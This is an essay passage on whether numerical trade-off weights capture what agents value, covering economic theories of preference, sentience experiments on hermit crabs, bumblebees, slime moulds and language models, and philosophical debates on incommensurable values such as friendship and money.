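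This doesn't mean that economists have to study the brain. Dietrich and List give the example of a cat that comes into the kitchen when its owner is preparing food. We can explain this much more easily by saying that the cat wants to eat and thinks there is food there than by tracing signals through its nerves. With the simpler explanation, we can also predict where the cat will go if it smells food in the living room. Gul and Pesendorfer also oppose reducing economics to neuroscience.

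A model can predict well even when its parts are wrong. Before the Bay Area's BART railway opened, McFadden's team used a survey and a logit model to forecast that it would carry 6.3% of trips to work. The official forecast was about 15%, and the true figure in 1975 was 6.2%. But McFadden says in *Access Magazine* that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons. It had overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport and the number who would still take the bus. The first error would tend to raise the BART forecast and the second to lower it. An economist who trusted every quantity in the model because the total was accurate would have been wrong about what travellers wanted.

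Dietrich and List can accept this, because they distinguish a theory that fits the observations from one that is true. Their argument gives stronger support to the claim that travellers have preferences than to any particular estimate of those preferences.

The route committee is a harder case because its choice of A over B depends on a voting rule as well as on its members' preferences, which are mental states. Some philosophers, including List in work with Philip Pettit, argue that organised groups can be agents with attitudes of their own. On that view, the committee's preference might count as one of its own mental states, though most economists who object to mentalism would find this strange.

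### Preferences as dispositions

Guala thinks both camps are wrong. For him, a preference is a disposition to choose in a certain way, given certain beliefs, and it can have many causes. For example, after pepperoni pizza once made him ill, Tony refuses it on three later occasions. The first time he feels sick at the thought of it, the second time he remembers what happened and decides against it, and the third time he refuses out of habit. Guala says Tony has the same preference throughout. Preferences are therefore not behaviour, because they depend on beliefs, and they needn't be mental, because a voting rule can also produce them.

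Guala compares preference with force in physics. Both gravity and magnetism are forces, but physicists need different theories to explain them. Similarly, an economist can use a department's preferences to predict its routes and leave others to explain where those preferences come from. Guala suggests explaining them with "sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans".

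Functionalists can reply that they have always expected the same mental state to have different causes in different agents. Guala acknowledges this reply but thinks it misses what economists are arguing about, which is how much they should learn from human psychology. According to Guala, calling a committee's preferences mental would be useful only if a single science of the mind could explain the preferences of people, groups and robots, and no such science seems likely.

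This seems too demanding. We can call both spring-driven and quartz devices clocks without a single theory of how they work, and a functionalist can say the same about minds. But Guala is right on the practical point that someone who wants to change a department's preferences has to know whether they come from its voting rules, its manual or its officials' feelings, and calling the preferences mental doesn't help with that.

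In *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* (2020), the philosopher Christopher Clarke doubts that there is a sharp line between mentalists and behaviourists. If a mental state is whatever plays a certain role between what happens to an agent and what it does, then a claim about the state may just be a claim about how the agent would respond to various circumstances. Behaviourists who allow hypothetical choices can accept such claims. To keep the two views distinct, a functionalist has to restrict what counts as a mental state, and Clarke thinks the restrictions are unattractive.

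Mentalists can still point to a difference in how choices change. Suppose one department keeps a figure of $50,000 a home in a spreadsheet that it uses for both freeways and bridges, while another has a separate habit for each, and the two habits happen to match. Under present conditions, the departments make the same choices. But if someone persuades the first department to spare more homes when it builds freeways, by changing the figure, it will also spare more when it builds bridges, whereas the second may not. The claim that a single state lies behind both sets of choices therefore predicts that they will change together, which could turn out to be false. Clarke regards such commitments about how choices can change as a risk for functionalists, but they also make the functionalist's claim more than a description of past choices.

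### Whether the department values homes

Whichever account of preference is right, a department can give homes a weight of $50,000 each even if no one in it cares about homes. The officials who follow the manual might be indifferent to the residents, and those who fear lawsuits might resent them. Anyone who thinks that valuing is just having weights must say that all three departments value homes, and value them equally relative to money.

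A mentalist about preference doesn't have to say this. A preference only has to motivate choices, but valuing something, on Scheffler's conditions, also involves emotions and a belief that it is worthwhile. The officials who feel sorry for the residents may meet those conditions, while the manual's readers may not.

On the view that weights are evidence of valuing, the $50,000 figure is only weak evidence that anyone at the department cares about homes, even if it predicts the department's routes very well. Manuals, lawsuits and votes are common in public bodies, and any of them could produce the same figure.

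## Crabs, bees and slime moulds: trade-offs as evidence of feeling

If a hermit crab puts up with electric shocks to keep a good shell, it isn't following a manual or voting rules, so a feeling seems a likelier explanation than it did for the highway department's routes. Many biologists treat such trade-offs as evidence that an animal is sentient, meaning that it has experiences that feel good or bad. If they are right, the weights in an animal's choices can reveal at least one part of valuing, even though the animal can't describe it. But an organism with no nervous system also weighs food against danger.

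### Why a trade-off is not a reflex

Someone who touches a hot pan usually pulls away before feeling any pain. Nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli, can trigger a response without any feeling, so an animal that flinches may not be in pain.

A simple reflex depends only on the stimulus, whatever the other risks or benefits of responding. *Trade-offs between predator avoidance and electric shock avoidance in hermit crabs* (Magee and Elwood, 2016) describes a test for such a reflex, in which experimenters give an animal a way to escape something harmful and vary what it would lose or risk by escaping. Magee and Elwood shocked crabs inside their shells while the crabs could smell a predator, a harmless animal or nothing. Leaving a shell is more dangerous when a predator is near. *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025), a review of such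 experiments, reports that it takes a higher voltage to drive crabs out when they smell a predator.

Showing that a behaviour isn't a reflex doesn't show that the animal feels anything. The argument linking trade-offs to feeling comes mainly from the physiologist Michel Cabanac, who argued that animals need a common currency to compare things as different as cold and sweetness, and that felt pleasure is that currency. In one of the experiments that Brown and Birch describe, Balasko and Cabanac made thirsty rats cross a tunnel to reach a drink. The rats drank a little more with each rise in the tunnel's temperature or the drink's sweetness, and the researchers could predict how much they would drink at a new combination of the two. The rats had something like a rate of substitution between warmth and sweetness. On Cabanac's explanation, the cold felt bad, the sweetness felt good, and the rats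 kept drinking as long as the experience felt good on balance.

### Hermit crabs in good and poor shells

Hermit crabs live in empty sea-snail shells and prefer some species of shell to others. Elwood and Appel (2009), in *Pain experience in hermit crabs?*, gave some crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Only shocked crabs left their shells, so the shock drove them out, not the handling or the tank. Fewer crabs left when the shell was from a preferred species.

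Most of the shocked crabs stayed in their shells, but when the experimenters later offered a new shell, shocked crabs were more likely than unshocked crabs to approach and enter it. They also reached it faster and inspected it for less time before moving in.

A companion experiment measured the trade-off by giving crabs one-second shocks at increasing voltages. Crabs in the preferred shells stayed in them until the shocks reached 17.7 volts on average, and those in the poorer shells until 14.99, according to the review *Changing priorities about protective shelters*. The better shells probably did not just block more of the current, because the type of shell did not affect when the crabs first reacted.

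These experiments can't rule out a direct competition between two signals. The crab is touching its shell while it receives the shock, so contact with a good shell might dampen the urge to escape without the crab comparing anything. The crab's later interest in new shells shows that the shock had a lasting effect, but an unfelt change in motivation could last too.

### Bumblebees and heated feeders

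Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, designed an experiment in which bees had to choose a feeder before they felt its heat or tasted its sugar solution. They tested 41 bees from eight colonies, one at a time. Each bee had four feeders. Two always held a 40% sugar solution, and the other two held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the bee's group. Each pair had its own colour. The bee first foraged with all four feeders at room temperature, and then with the two that always held 40% heated to 55°C.

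When all four feeders held 40% sugar, the bees took half their feeds from the first pair while it was cool but only 30% once it was hot, so they disliked the heat. They fed from the hot feeders more often when the cool ones held a weaker sugar solution. Brown and Birch note that most bees chose the hot feeders when the difference in sugar was large.

That alone wouldn't show a trade-off, because even when no feeder is hot, bees visit a good feeder more if the alternatives are worse. Gibbons and colleagues therefore checked whether the quality of the alternative mattered more when the good feeders were hot. It did, but with 32 bees in the comparison, the result was only just statistically significant (P = 0.039).

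The colours matter because a bee can't tell how strong an unscented sugar solution is without tasting it. The average number of times a bee landed on a feeder without feeding fell from 2.45 on the first trip to 1.09 on the last, evidently because the bees had learned where to go from colour or position. The experimenters also varied which colour marked the better feeders, so a liking for yellow can't explain the choices. In a follow-up that Brown and Birch describe, ten bees made the same pattern of choices when the feeders were empty.

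A bee that chooses from memory must be combining heat and sugar in its brain, so one sensation can't just be masking the other at the moment of choice, as it might in the crab. Every bee met the cool feeders first, so practice or tiredness could have contributed to the change between stages. A more serious problem is that a brain can learn how good each colour is without feeling anything. Gibbons and colleagues say that their result is consistent with pain but "not a formal proof". *Do Insects Have Emotions?* makes a similar point about experiments in which an unexpected sip of sugar made bees readier to accept ambiguous options. One can describe those bees as having a stronger appetite, without mentioning emotion.

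### A trade-off without a nervous system

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with millions of nuclei. It can spread over 900 square centimetres and crawls towards food by pushing out parts of itself. It avoids light, which damages its nuclei and slows its growth.

Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Food quality and the risk of light exposure affect patch‐choice decisions*, offered slime moulds two patches of food, one better than the other. With both patches in the shade, every slime mould chose the better one, however small the difference and whether or not it was starving. When the experimenters put the better patch in the light, the slime moulds still chose it if it was much better, but took the shaded food if the difference was small. A later review, *Brainless but Multi-Headed* (Beekman and Latty, 2015), put the threshold at five times the concentration of the shaded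 food. If the shaded food were 1% oatmeal, for example, 3% would not be enough to draw the slime mould into the light, but 6% would.

This behaviour counts as weighting, since the slime mould gives up safety only when it gets enough extra food in return. It can also make finer adjustments. In *Thoughts from the forest floor*, Reid (2023) describes an experiment in which a slime mould had to connect two food sources across a partly lit area. It grew a bent tube that was longer than necessary but had more of its length in the dark. The brighter the light, the more of the tube was in the dark.

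Researchers know roughly how the slime mould weighs food against light. As Reid explains, the cell is a mass of small regions that pulse. Food makes the nearby regions pulse faster and soften, so the cell's contents flow towards it. Light makes regions stiffen, which restricts the flow. Each region pulls its neighbours towards its own rhythm, so the effects spread. Tubes that carry more flow grow thicker and then carry more still, until most of the cell has moved one way. Food and light therefore both act on the flow of material through the cell. This flow gives the slime mould a common currency for comparing them, but nothing about the mechanism suggests that the currency is pleasure.

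The weights a slime mould gives to food and light aren't perfectly stable. If it has no preference between two combinations of them, it acquires one when the experimenter adds a third, inferior option. But Beekman and Latty point out that humans, bees and birds also change their preferences in this way, so the change is no reason to deny that the slime mould is making a trade-off.

### Which step fails

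The argument from trade-offs to feeling has roughly five steps:

1. The animal accepts more harm when the reward is greater.
2. Its response is therefore not a simple reflex, and something in the animal combines harm with reward.
3. To combine such different things, the animal needs a common scale.
4. In people, pleasure and pain provide that scale.
5. So the animal probably has pleasure and pain too.

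The slime mould satisfies the first three. Anyone who thinks it feels nothing has to reject the move to the fifth, because a common scale doesn't have to consist of feelings.

Steps 3 and 4 are also open to question. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* defends a common scale but allows that an agent may need one only while learning what its options are worth, not each time it chooses. Brown has argued against step 4 that pain often makes comparison harder. A person who has just stubbed a toe is in a bad position to weigh up anything, and someone deciding about an operation may think more clearly when looking at a scan than when feeling the pain.

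One could keep the whole argument by accepting that slime moulds feel. Brown and Birch take a similar but milder position on the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. The worm will cross a barrier of harmful copper or fructose to reach the smell of food, and is more likely to cross if the smell is stronger, the barrier is weaker or the worm is hungrier. Brown and Birch think it would be wrong to reject a test of sentience only because this worm passes it, since nobody can be sure that the worm isn't sentient.

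But biologists have found that the worm does this with a very simple mechanism. In some cases the decision needs just three neurons, two that sense the chemicals and one that adds up their signals. Brembs, a neurogeneticist, writes in a commentary on Birch's work that a single inhibitory synapse, through which one neuron makes another less active, explains the worm's trade-off between hunger and the risk of drying out.

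How strongly a trade-off counts as evidence depends on how often organisms without feelings make trade-offs. Suppose someone thinks a species has a 50% chance of being sentient, and that 90% of sentient species make trade-offs. If only 30% of other species do, observing a trade-off should raise the probability of sentience to 75%. If 80% do, it should rise only to about 53%. Nobody knows the real figures, but the trade-offs made by slime moulds and worms are a reason to move towards 53%.

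### Looking for further signs

Brown and Birch conclude that trade-offs are useful evidence only alongside other signs, and that the mechanism behind a trade-off matters more than the trade-off itself. They set out seven possible mechanisms, four of which involve feeling. If we apply these mechanisms to the bees, four of the seven could produce the same landings on the hot feeder.

| How the bee comes to choose the hot feeder | Whether it involves feeling |
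|---|---|
| The bee imagines or remembers the heat and the sweetness, and the stronger feeling wins | Yes, at the time of choosing |
| Past feelings of heat and sweetness formed a habit | Yes, but only during learning |
| Unfelt reward signals formed the habit | No |
| Hunger suppresses the bee's response to heat | No |

Brown and Birch consider a trade-off better evidence of feeling if the animal combines information from several senses or over time, and uses it to evaluate things around it. Hermit crabs, for example, judge a shell by its colour, fit, weight and size, and can do so by sight, touch or memory. They also consider it better evidence if the trade-off interacts with attention and memory, and if strong stimuli trigger a fast, centralised response that overrides slower ways of deciding. Brown and Birch think the trade-offs of rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees have some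 of these features, and that those of nematodes have none.

Others put more weight on learning. According to *Consciousness at sea*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith sees no reason to think that evaluations are always felt, since even bacteria approach some things and withdraw from others. He suggests that feeling arises only when an animal can learn, in an open-ended way, to associate its own actions with their effects. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* likewise argues that feeling can't accompany every choice, and limits feeling to choices that animals learn and use later, or that involve a set of actions in a complex situation.

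A test based on learning has to specify the kind of learning, because slime moulds learn too. Reid describes slime moulds that had to cross a bridge containing bitter quinine to reach food. Over five days they became less reluctant to cross, but they still avoided caffeine, so they had not simply become tired or generally insensitive. Getting used to quinine is much simpler than learning that yellow means hot but sweet. Still, if a single cell is capable of some kind of learning, then learning alone is no better a test of feeling than making trade-offs.

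Brown and Birch suggest experiments that could separate the mechanisms. If felt heat grabs a bee's attention more than remembered heat does, a bee already standing on a hot feeder should need more sugar to stay than it needed to land. Two rates of substitution for the same heat and sugar would then be a clue to how the bee decides, but not a decisive one. People sometimes accept more pain now to avoid dreading a smaller pain later, and so give more weight to a pain they only imagine.

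The main weakness of this approach is that nobody has yet linked the signs to feeling, even in humans. Researchers have compared conscious and unconscious vision in detail, but Brown and Birch are unsure if anyone has studied whether people can make trade-offs just as well without conscious experience.

### Weighting as a separate question from feeling

The other response to the slime mould is that it really does weigh food against light, but that whether it feels anything is a separate question. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* treats valuation as something biologists can study without assuming that it is felt. On this view, Cabanac's common currency offers an explanation of how animals choose but does not show that every such choice involves conscious pleasure. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an ethics research centre, similarly argues that consciousness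 and the ability to process information while interacting with an environment can each occur without the other.

The two sides agree about what the slime mould does and that its trade-off is poor evidence of feeling. They disagree about whether a richer trade-off, such as the crab's, would be better evidence or only a more complicated case of weighting. A rich trade-off could be evidence of feeling even though the definition of a weight doesn't include feeling. That depends on whether such trade-offs usually occur together with other signs of sentience, which Brown and Birch say researchers don't yet know.

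The slime mould is a harder case than the highway department for the claim that valuing is just having weights, because the department's officials at least have minds. The claim implies that a single cell values oatmeal and darkness, which can be true only in a much weaker sense than the walker values quiet.

Evidence that a crab feels pain would not show that it values its shell. If a shock hurts a crab, the crab has a feeling that affects what it does, which is one ingredient of valuing. Scheffler's conditions also require the crab to believe that its shell is worth keeping and to experience its emotions as merited, and shock experiments don't test for either.

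### Criteria for sentience

Governments have to decide how to treat crabs before anyone settles these questions. The best-known criteria come from a report that Birch and colleagues wrote for the British government in 2021. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, divide them into four neurobiological and four behavioural criteria. The neurobiological ones are nociceptors (nerve cells that detect harm), brain regions that integrate information, connections between the two, and responses that painkillers or anaesthetics can change. The behavioural ones are motivational trade-offs, flexible self-protection such as tending a wound, learning that goes beyond getting used to a stimulus, and seeking out painkillers when injured.

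A slime mould can't meet the criteria that require nerves or a brain, so its trade-offs are weak evidence of feeling under this framework. That is sensible if feeling needs a nervous system, but the trade-offs don't show that it does.

BJGP Life's *Sentience without borders* links the criteria to the UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022. Elwood (2025) says in *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* that UK law now recognises crustaceans as sentient but still allows them to be treated as before, although large retailers have asked their suppliers to change how they rear and kill them. After decades of experiments that involved shocking crabs, Elwood thinks we can't know whether they feel pain.

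Recent critics disagree about what is wrong with the criteria. Fischer and colleagues want to keep the precautionary approach but revise it so that fewer non-sentient animals pass. Brembs has a more basic objection. In fruit flies, rising dopamine during courtship gradually suppresses the neurons that detect threats, so a male ignores danger because dopamine has adjusted its valuation, not because it has weighed a decision. Brembs expects neurobiologists to find more cases like this, and warns that every criterion based on classifying behaviour could disappear in the same way, as neural circuits come to explain each "trade-off".

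If that objection means that a behaviour with a known mechanism can't involve feeling, it would rule out feeling in human trade-offs too, since they also depend on neurons. A complete wiring diagram of someone with toothache wouldn't show that the tooth didn't hurt. The worm's circuit matters as evidence because it is so small and there is no sign that the worm represents anything beyond the chemicals touching it.

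A more promising check is to test proposed signs of feeling on systems that are probably unconscious. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* describes rats without the upper parts of their brains, which react to a painful stimulus and then go straight back to grooming, while intact rats lick the injury and avoid the experimenter. Reacting is therefore a poor sign of pain, and lasting avoidance may be a better one. If rats without these brain parts also traded cold against sweetness as intact rats do, Cabanac's argument would be much weaker.

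### Stipulated pain in language models

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) adapted the method for language models, partly to avoid relying on what models say about themselves. They told nine models to choose 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points, and to get as many points as possible. All nine chose 3 every time. The researchers then told the models that choosing 3 would also bring a momentary pain, rated from 1 to 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 when the pain was mild and a lower number when it was severe. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain, which looks like lexicographic choice but may come from training to avoid harmful content.

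The trade-offs were less orderly when the researchers described the pain in words. Command R+ gave up the point when the pain was "extremely intense" but took it again when the pain was "excruciating".

Keeling and colleagues consider trade-offs weaker evidence of feeling in these models than in animals, which share an evolutionary history and some features of their nervous systems with us. A crab in these experiments also receives a real shock, whereas the models are only told in text that pain would follow. A model trained on human writing could have learned how strongly pain moves people and imitated them, even if the prospect of pain doesn't move it. Birch's later paper with Brown, on animals, gives another reason for caution, since the same trade-off can come from mechanisms with or without feeling. Keeling and colleagues suggest examining the models' internal workings, much as biologists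 traced the worm's trade-off to its neurons.

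## Refusing to trade friendship for money: valuing without an exchange rate

A hermit crab will leave even a good shell if the shock is strong enough, but many people say that no sum of money would make them give up a friend, and that the offer would insult them. In his 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom*, the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that refusing to compare friends with money is part of being a friend. If he is right, some of the things people value most have no exchange rate with money, and anyone who uses such rates to measure what people value will miss them.

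### A month away from a spouse

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes an example from Raz in which someone offers you a large amount of money to leave your spouse for a month. Raz thinks you would be indignant. This is different from having a very high price. A homeowner who would sell only for $2 million will turn down $1.5 million without taking offence, and she will listen to a higher offer. Offering you more money to leave your spouse would probably make the insult worse.

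Yet people often leave spouses and friends for money by taking jobs elsewhere. Chang (2001) sets out Raz's case in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* and adds similar ones. Most people would refuse a lump sum to be exposed to a carcinogen, but many accept a higher wage for a job that exposes them to one.

Suppose a man is offered $20,000 to stay away from his wife for a month and refuses. He then takes a month's work on an oil rig because it pays $10,000 more than similar work at home. A model with only two attributes, his wife's company and money, can't fit both choices. The first implies that a month of her company is worth at least $20,000 to him, and the second implies that it is worth at most $10,000.

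Raz explains the difference by what the two acts symbolise. Work is one part of a life, and people are entitled to decide how to balance it with companionship. Accepting money not to see someone shows a lack of respect for that person, and social conventions determine which acts have this meaning.

An analyst could fit the man's choices by adding an attribute, just as "largest on offer" explained the polite guest's choices. The man would then care about company, money and not selling his wife's company. Raz considers a ranking of this kind, in which avoiding a direct exchange comes first, having the companion second and having the money third. He accepts that it is consistent with what people choose but denies that it represents how they value companionship. He thinks they regard companionship and money as incommensurable, meaning neither is better than the other, nor are they equally good.

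### Whether friends must refuse to compare

Raz concludes by elimination that friendship and money are incommensurable. When someone refuses to trade a friendship for money, she expresses a high regard for the friendship. She couldn't have that regard if she thought the money was better, or just as good. If she thought the friendship was better, Raz argues, she should be willing to buy friends, and people refuse to do that too. Raz doesn't think people who put money first are making a mistake, but he says they are "simply incapable of having friends".

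Chang raises several objections:

- Someone who thinks her friendship is worth more than a dollar is comparing the two, but this hardly disqualifies her as a friend.
- Many people have never considered whether friendship and money are comparable. It would be odd if their answer to a philosopher's question determined whether they had ever had friends.
- Incommensurability is symmetrical. If friendship is incommensurable with money, money is equally incommensurable with friendship, so believing this can't express a higher regard for friendship.
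- People may refuse to buy friends only because it is impossible, since friendships take time to develop. A lonely yacht owner who could give God the yacht in return for a past and future shared with a friend might well accept.

The example of the dollar seems to refute the claim that friends must believe in incommensurability. It doesn't affect the weaker claim that a friend must be disposed to refuse such offers and resent them, which Chang accepts for the sake of argument. She also agrees that anyone willing to sell a friendship for a dollar doesn't know what it is to be a friend. So making some choices may well be part of friendship, even if holding a theory about comparing values isn't.

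### A very large weight or absolute priority

Chang imagines a billionaire who offers a million dollars to anyone who will end a close friendship with a woman called Eve. Suppose Helen refuses the offer. An analyst could explain her refusal by giving the friendship a very large weight. If each extra dollar matters as much to Helen as the last and the friendship is worth $50 million to her, she will refuse $1 million but accept $51 million. A larger weight only raises the price she would accept, so this model treats her like the homeowner. Her refusals can't show that she has no price, because nobody can test her with unlimited offers.

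The analyst could instead give friendship lexicographic priority, so that money only breaks ties. Helen would then refuse any sum, but she would also have to put the smallest gain to a friendship ahead of any sum. If collecting a million dollars made her five minutes late for coffee with Eve, and this made the coffee even slightly worse, she would have to turn the money down. Chang gives the example of a dull, slightly awkward friendship with the local butcher, which is better to have than not but which Chang thinks is clearly worth less than what a million dollars could buy.

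Chang suggests that a particular friendship can be "emphatically better" than a sum of money, meaning that it would still be better no matter how much money was added. This doesn't imply that every friendship, or every small improvement in one, is better than every sum.

An additive model can represent this refusal if the value of money levels off. Suppose that m million dollars are worth m ÷ (m + 1) to Helen. One million is worth 0.5 and nine million 0.9, but no sum is worth as much as 1. Let her friendship with Eve be worth 2, a friendship with the butcher 0.1 and five minutes of coffee 0.00001. She would never sell her friendship with Eve, but she would give up the friendship with the butcher for about $111,000 and five minutes of coffee for a little over $10. So a finite weight implies a price only if the value of money has no upper limit.

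The curve is plausible only if the money buys nothing but ordinary goods. If the million would pay for an operation to save Helen's mother, she would be comparing a friendship with a life, and Chang excludes such cases. The model still needs an extra attribute to explain the man on the oil rig, and it doesn't explain why Helen is insulted.

### When a thousand dollars doesn't settle it

Another option is to leave a gap in Helen's preferences, so that she prefers neither the friendship nor the money and isn't indifferent between them. Economists usually assume that preferences have no such gaps, but a person may be unable to say, for example, whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda go extinct (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

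Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to distinguish a gap in preferences from indifference. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) applies it to a choice between careers in corporate law and philosophy where neither seems better after careful thought.

1. Suppose the two careers are equally good.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the original legal career.
3. The legal career with an extra $1,000 must then be better than the philosophical career.

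To many people, $1,000 doesn't seem to settle the choice between the careers. If they are right, the careers weren't equally good to begin with. By contrast, the applicant with two job offers was indifferent between them, and an extra $50 a month was enough to decide her choice.

Helen fits this pattern only partly. Adding a dollar to the million doesn't change her mind, but she isn't torn, because she prefers to keep the friendship. If she had no preference, she would have no reason to object to taking the money. Incomplete preference is therefore a better description of someone choosing a career than of someone who refuses to give up a friend for money.

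Even for careers, the chooser may not know which is better. Chang replies with a choice between coffee and tea. You can know how both taste to you and find neither tastier, yet a slightly more fragrant cup of the same tea might still not taste better than the coffee. It is hard to see what else you could need to know about their taste.

She also has a version of the argument that doesn't depend on judging a particular pair. It starts with a legal career that pays so little that it is worse than the philosophical one, then raises the salary gradually until the legal career is better. If a single dollar can't take it from worse to better, then at some salary in between it is neither. The careers can't be equally good at that salary, because then 50 cents less would make law worse and 50 cents more would make it better, so a single dollar would take it from worse to better.

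This resembles the old puzzle about how many hairs a man can lose before he is bald. John Broome and others think "better than" is vague in the same way as "bald". On their view, it can be indeterminate whether law is better, worse or equally good, in which case none of these three claims is false. Chang denies that the hard cases are borderline in this way.

### A fourth relation

Philosophers have usually assumed that if neither of two things is better and they aren't equally good, they can't be compared at all. Chang proposes a fourth possibility, which she calls being on a par. For example, Mozart and Michelangelo may be on a par in creativity.

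To show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity, Chang imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with the hopeless Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks that one small change in a single respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable with" is itself vague, so the series may be another version of the puzzle about baldness.

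Parity would explain why some weights can't be exact. Suppose that, for one person, the legal career is clearly worse than the philosophical one below $90,000 a year, clearly better above $140,000, and on a par in between. Offering her other salaries would not narrow this range to a single figure, whereas more trials could narrow the bracket around the walker's value for quiet. She still has to choose, and her choices within the range might look like those of someone who has an exact rate that changes from day to day.

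Such choices can also cost an agent money. A musician might swap her career for a slightly worse legal one, later swap that for a slightly worse musical one, and then pay to get her first career back. Broome thinks this needn't be irrational if she disowns her earlier choices when she changes her mind.

Parity isn't Chang's explanation for Helen's refusal, though. She thinks a close friendship is better than the money.

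### Outrage at considering the exchange

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, tested how people react to "taboo trade-offs", which set money against something a community treats as beyond price. In one experiment, students from campus political groups judged five routine deals, such as paying someone to clean a house, and nine taboo ones, such as buying votes, body organs or the right to adopt an orphan. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 2.68 for the routine deals and 4.48 for the taboo ones. Libertarians hardly objected to either, so which deals people consider taboo depends partly on their politics.

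In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager. In some versions, he could spend $1 million on either a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or equipment and salaries. In others, he had one liver available for transplant and had to choose between Johnny and another sick boy, which the researchers call a tragic trade-off. Robert decided either quickly and easily or only after long thought. The table shows average outrage at his decision, whichever option he took.

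| Robert's choice | Quick decision | Slow decision |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny's life or $1 million | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Johnny's life or another boy's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

When Robert chose Johnny over the money, outrage averaged 1.51 if he had decided quickly and about 3.4 if slowly. In both cases he valued Johnny's life above $1 million, so an analyst who recorded only his choices couldn't tell the cases apart. Tetlock and colleagues take the difference as evidence that merely considering such an exchange makes a person morally suspect.

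But the participants may have been estimating Robert's weights. People usually take longer over close decisions, so a slow decision suggests that Robert valued Johnny's life at barely more than $1 million. A slow choice between two boys suggests that he valued them about equally, which most people would approve of. Researchers could test this by telling participants that Robert would have paid ten times as much but still spent an afternoon calculating. If participants were just as outraged, they would be objecting to the comparison itself.

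The participants' behaviour fits the researchers' explanation somewhat better. People who had read about the money were more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign than those who had read about the two boys (4.88 versus 4.06 on the same scale). Tetlock and colleagues suggest that these readers felt tainted by thinking about the exchange and wanted to reaffirm their values. They also accept a simpler explanation, that the story made helping sick people seem more urgent.

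*Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone presents it as routine or tragic. Robert could say that the $1 million would buy equipment to save other children. If that is true, people learn something about what the money can do and may reasonably change their minds. But if he is only describing salaries in a nicer way, their earlier refusal probably had more to do with the wording than with Johnny.

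Such trades show that people who call a life priceless may still act as if it had a price. This is a problem for anyone who says lives or friendships have infinite weight, but less of one for Raz, who expects people to refuse to trade a friend's company for cash and still move away for a better job.

### The unwilling addict

Helen's refusal is a choice that an observer can record, but people can also value something they almost never choose. In *What is it like to be an addict*, Flanagan recalls sincerely wanting not to use, telling family and mental health professionals so, and then using again and again. An analyst who saw only his choices would give the drug a large weight and sobriety a small one.

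Holton and Berridge (2014) argue in *Addiction between compulsion and choice* that an addict's desire for the drug becomes largely independent of what he likes or thinks good. They add that people who can't control the brain system behind a desire may still have some control over how it affects their actions. So an addict's choices aren't just reflexes, but the strength of his desire is a poor guide to what he cares about.

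David Lewis's 1989 paper *Dispositional theories of value* defines a value, roughly, as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. This definition would be circular if valuing something meant believing it valuable, so Lewis proposes that to value something is to desire to desire it. An unwilling addict desires the drug but wants to be rid of that desire, so on this account he doesn't value the drug.

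A choice weight reflects the addict's desire for the drug but not his desire to stop wanting it. Other choices may reveal that second desire. If he would pay $5,000 for a treatment that ended his craving, his willingness to pay shows how much he values being free of it, at least when he is calm enough to decide.

Gary Watson objected to this kind of theory in his 1975 paper *Free Agency*. A desire about a desire is only another desire, so it isn't clear why it should have more authority than the first. Someone might want to enjoy opera just to impress his colleagues. Watson distinguished what a person judges worth doing from what most strongly motivates him. For example, a squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racket without seeing anything good in doing so. On this view, a weight captures what a person values only when his motivation follows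 his judgement, which isn't true of the addict.

Watson later decided that he had confused valuing something with judging it good. Kubala notes that people can judge any number of things good but have a limited capacity to be moved by them. The addict's belief that sobriety is good therefore doesn't establish that he values it. His shame after using and his repeated attempts to stop are better evidence.

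### Love, respect and regret

Elizabeth Anderson argues that people value different things in ways that differ in kind as well as in strength. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* describes her account using the example of parents who love their children. They feel proud when their children achieve something and alarmed when their children are in danger. Someone who values a painting might admire it and protect it from damp, but wouldn't feel a parent's pride in it.

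Suppose a collector would pay $5,000 to save a painting and $5,000 to save her dog. The two have the same weight relative to money. That weight correctly predicts what she would pay, but it doesn't reflect her worry about whether the dog is in pain.

Anderson concludes that there is often no good reason to compare such things. If the only way to save your dying mother were to give up a friendship, she thinks you should ask what you owe each person, not add up their value on a common scale. Chang replies that comparison doesn't require a common unit, since we can tell without one that a friendship is better than a stick of gum. This is a good reply to the claim that such things can't be compared, but it doesn't affect Anderson's point that a single quantity can't describe how someone values them.

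Scheffler's conditions for valuing give choice a larger role. A weight partly captures the tendency to see reasons, because someone who treats a friend's needs as reasons will usually give up time or money to meet them. But it doesn't capture the belief and the emotions that Scheffler also requires, or some of the ways people treat things as reasons. Helen, for example, may refuse the million without ever treating it as a reason to end the friendship.

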